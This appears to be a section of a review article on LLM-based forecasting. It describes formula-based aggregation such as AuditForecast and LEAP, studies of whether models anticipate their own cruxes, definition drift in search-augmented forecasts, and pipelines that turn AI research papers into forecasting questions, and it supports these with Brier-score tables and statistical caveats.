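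### Combining the answers by rule

A language model can estimate the parts and leave the final calculation to a formula. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, do this with a system called AuditForecast. It first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question and uses it to calculate a base probability. For a share price, this is usually a standard statistical distribution of price changes. The agent then lists circumstances that the model leaves out and gives each a multiplier. The formula works with odds, which are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no:

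final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Unlike the probabilities in a chain, the multipliers can be above or below 1, so adding more of them does not automatically push the forecast towards zero. But multiplying them is correct only if each contributes separate evidence. Suppose the base probability is 30%, which is odds of 0.43, and two news reports each seem to double the odds. Multiplying gives odds of 1.71, or 63%. If both reports describe the same event, only one doubling is justified, which gives 46%. AuditForecast therefore has the agent check whether the base probability already accounts for a circumstance and whether two circumstances have the same cause.

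The table shows Brier scores for GPT-5.4 on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The search agent reads the news and gives a probability without a formula. Kalshi is a prediction market like Polymarket.

| Questions | Search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, shares | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
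| Kalshi, all topics | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |

AuditForecast also used fewer searches than the search agent at medium and high reasoning effort, so more research can't easily explain its advantage. The gain was largest for prices, where a good formula exists. For sports on Polymarket there was almost no gain, and all three methods did about as badly as always forecasting 50%. On 369 questions about whether a price would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.094.

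Cao and colleagues also compared the formula with having the model weigh the same kinds of evidence in prose. The formula scored 0.0764 (lower is better). The prose method scored 0.0815, slightly worse than the base probability alone, which scored 0.0802. But the test covered only 37 events. If the two methods' scores on a single event typically differ by 0.05, the standard error of the average difference is 0.008, which is larger than the 0.005 gap between the formula and the prose method.

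A formula also can't correct bad inputs. Another language model reviewed the multipliers for share prices after the outcomes were known. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and found that the agent exaggerated effects more often than it understated them. The agent also sometimes left out the most important factor. For shares on 22 April, it listed a ceasefire involving Iran in only about half of its forecasts, although the ceasefire was moving the whole market and often appeared in the agent's search summaries.

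In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a system in which a model judges how probable the evidence would be if a given answer were true, and a fixed formula combines these likelihoods with a starting probability. Given the same evidence, the system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that reads everything at once, and the advantage remained when both had the same computing budget. This is better evidence that structure helps than the FutureSearch trial, although the test set mixes forecasting with tasks about finding information, which may respond differently.

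### Whether models know their own cruxes

The pipeline depends on good subquestions, which a model has to choose before researching them. CruxBench tested such choices against market prices. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ask whether models can predict what their own forecasts will disagree about. They define a crux as a subquestion on which several forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

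For 59 college basketball games, a model wrote nine forecasts per game from a fixed collection of scouting reports. For 15 Metaculus questions, agents wrote about 30 forecasts each and did their own web searches. In both cases, a model listed the likely cruxes in advance, and another procedure compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find where they actually disagreed.

The researchers then took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that were the same question, and calculated the share of groups with cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from.

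| Measure | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with cruxes from both lists | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| The same after shuffling | 39.2% | 70.9% |
| Events below their own baseline | 55 of 59 | 13 of 15 |

The shuffled figure is the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from one pool. An overlap below it means that the two lists differ systematically, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one of the model's questions was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

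When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the gap between the overlap and its baseline in basketball shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%. Taking the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked much better, with an overlap of 18.8% against a baseline of 25.1% in basketball, and 48.5% against 44.0% for the Metaculus questions. A pipeline might therefore choose better subquestions if the model first wrote several complete forecasts and compared them, though the researchers did not test whether this makes the final forecast more accurate.

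The size of the gap is uncertain. The study used mostly small models, and drawing the predicted cruxes a second time changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. In the Metaculus test, the model that named the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasts used web searches. The study also relied on a single automatic tool to match cruxes.

A more basic limit is that disagreement between forecasts doesn't measure the value of information. The researchers count every crux equally, whether it would move the forecast by one point or by thirty. If all nine forecasts wrongly assume that a star player is fit, his fitness isn't a crux by the researchers' definition, but checking it could improve every forecast. The advance list may therefore contain useful subquestions that the comparison misses.

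### When the question changes on the way

The agent that answers a subquestion can also interpret it differently from the model that wrote it. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, call a related error *definition drift*. They tested four models on 150 questions, both with up to ten news snippets and without any. One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without the news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and correctly answered yes. The snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and opens registration months earlier. After reading them, the model answered no.

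This is unnoticed substitution. The model's answer was reasonable for the trucking show, and more research on that show would only have made the model surer of the wrong answer. Two other errors look similar, though Karkar and Chopra classify them separately. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model switched from no to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. It seems to have answered whether people were talking about the tariffs rather than whether the tariffs would be in force by the deadline. Another model read about record stock market highs and wrongly predicted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on a certain day.

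Across all four models and six topics, the news made little difference on average, with 64% of answers correct without it and 62% with it. Accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment, but each topic had only 25 questions. The researchers give one example of definition drift but don't report how often it occurred. The benchmark study *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) also lists misunderstanding sources among the main weaknesses of model forecasters.

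Models can make the same switch when they judge what happened. One question in the FutureSearch set was whether an American government website would list certain road-safety grants between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, saw that its last update fell within those dates, and answered based on what the page said in January rather than what it had said by the deadline. Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or looked up archived copies of the page. An expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions and found four wrong.

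The agents in the pipeline aren't given the target, so they can't use it to interpret an ambiguous subquestion. To prevent ambiguity, the instructions require a definition of every relevant term. The final model is given both the target and the subquestions, so it could detect that an answer addresses the wrong question, but by then the research on that subquestion has been wasted.

### Forecasts about AI

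Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI progress. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) applies FutureSearch's tools to AI progress more directly. Its pipeline reads a research paper, writes questions about the future based on the paper's claims, filters them and forecasts the ones that remain. It produced more than 300 candidate questions from six sources and kept 16. Two of these are about automating AI research and come from the METR paper on time horizons.

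For the most important questions from each source, the pipeline makes up to four estimates. The first combines several models' direct forecasts, the second is a forecast made after researching five subquestions, and the third is calculated from four component probabilities using an explicit formula. For the fourth, a model makes a fresh estimate of the whole and reconciles it with the others. Hillebrandt reports that the first two estimates usually agree within 10 percentage points. The third sometimes differs more, often because the formula does not fully capture how the components depend on one another, a problem that also affected Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination. The reconciled estimate usually lies between the direct forecast and the calculated one, which may make it more accurate or may just average a good estimate with a bad one.

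The filters also make the pipeline more likely to produce measurable stand-ins, because questions that can be settled from public data are more likely to pass. Suppose the pipeline replaces METR's threshold of a month of human work with the question of whether METR will publish a horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that an AI system reaches that horizon and, if one does, a 50% chance that METR has long enough tasks to measure it. The chance of publication is then 40%. A reader who took that as the chance that AI can do a month's work would underestimate it by half.

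Hillebrandt's pipeline does not estimate a date for AGI. He calls the forecasts calibrated in his title, but their deadlines are in late 2027 and none of the outcomes is known yet. The method can't be tested on the date of AGI itself until AGI arrives.

Researchers could learn more by running the pipeline on many short-term questions about AI, such as ones about benchmark scores and product releases. The share of redraws that favoured subquestions in the FutureSearch trial implies a standard error of about 0.006 for 500 questions. At that level of noise, reliably detecting a gain of 0.009 would take about 1,500 questions. With Hillebrandt's 16 questions, the standard error would be about 0.03, more than three times the gain.
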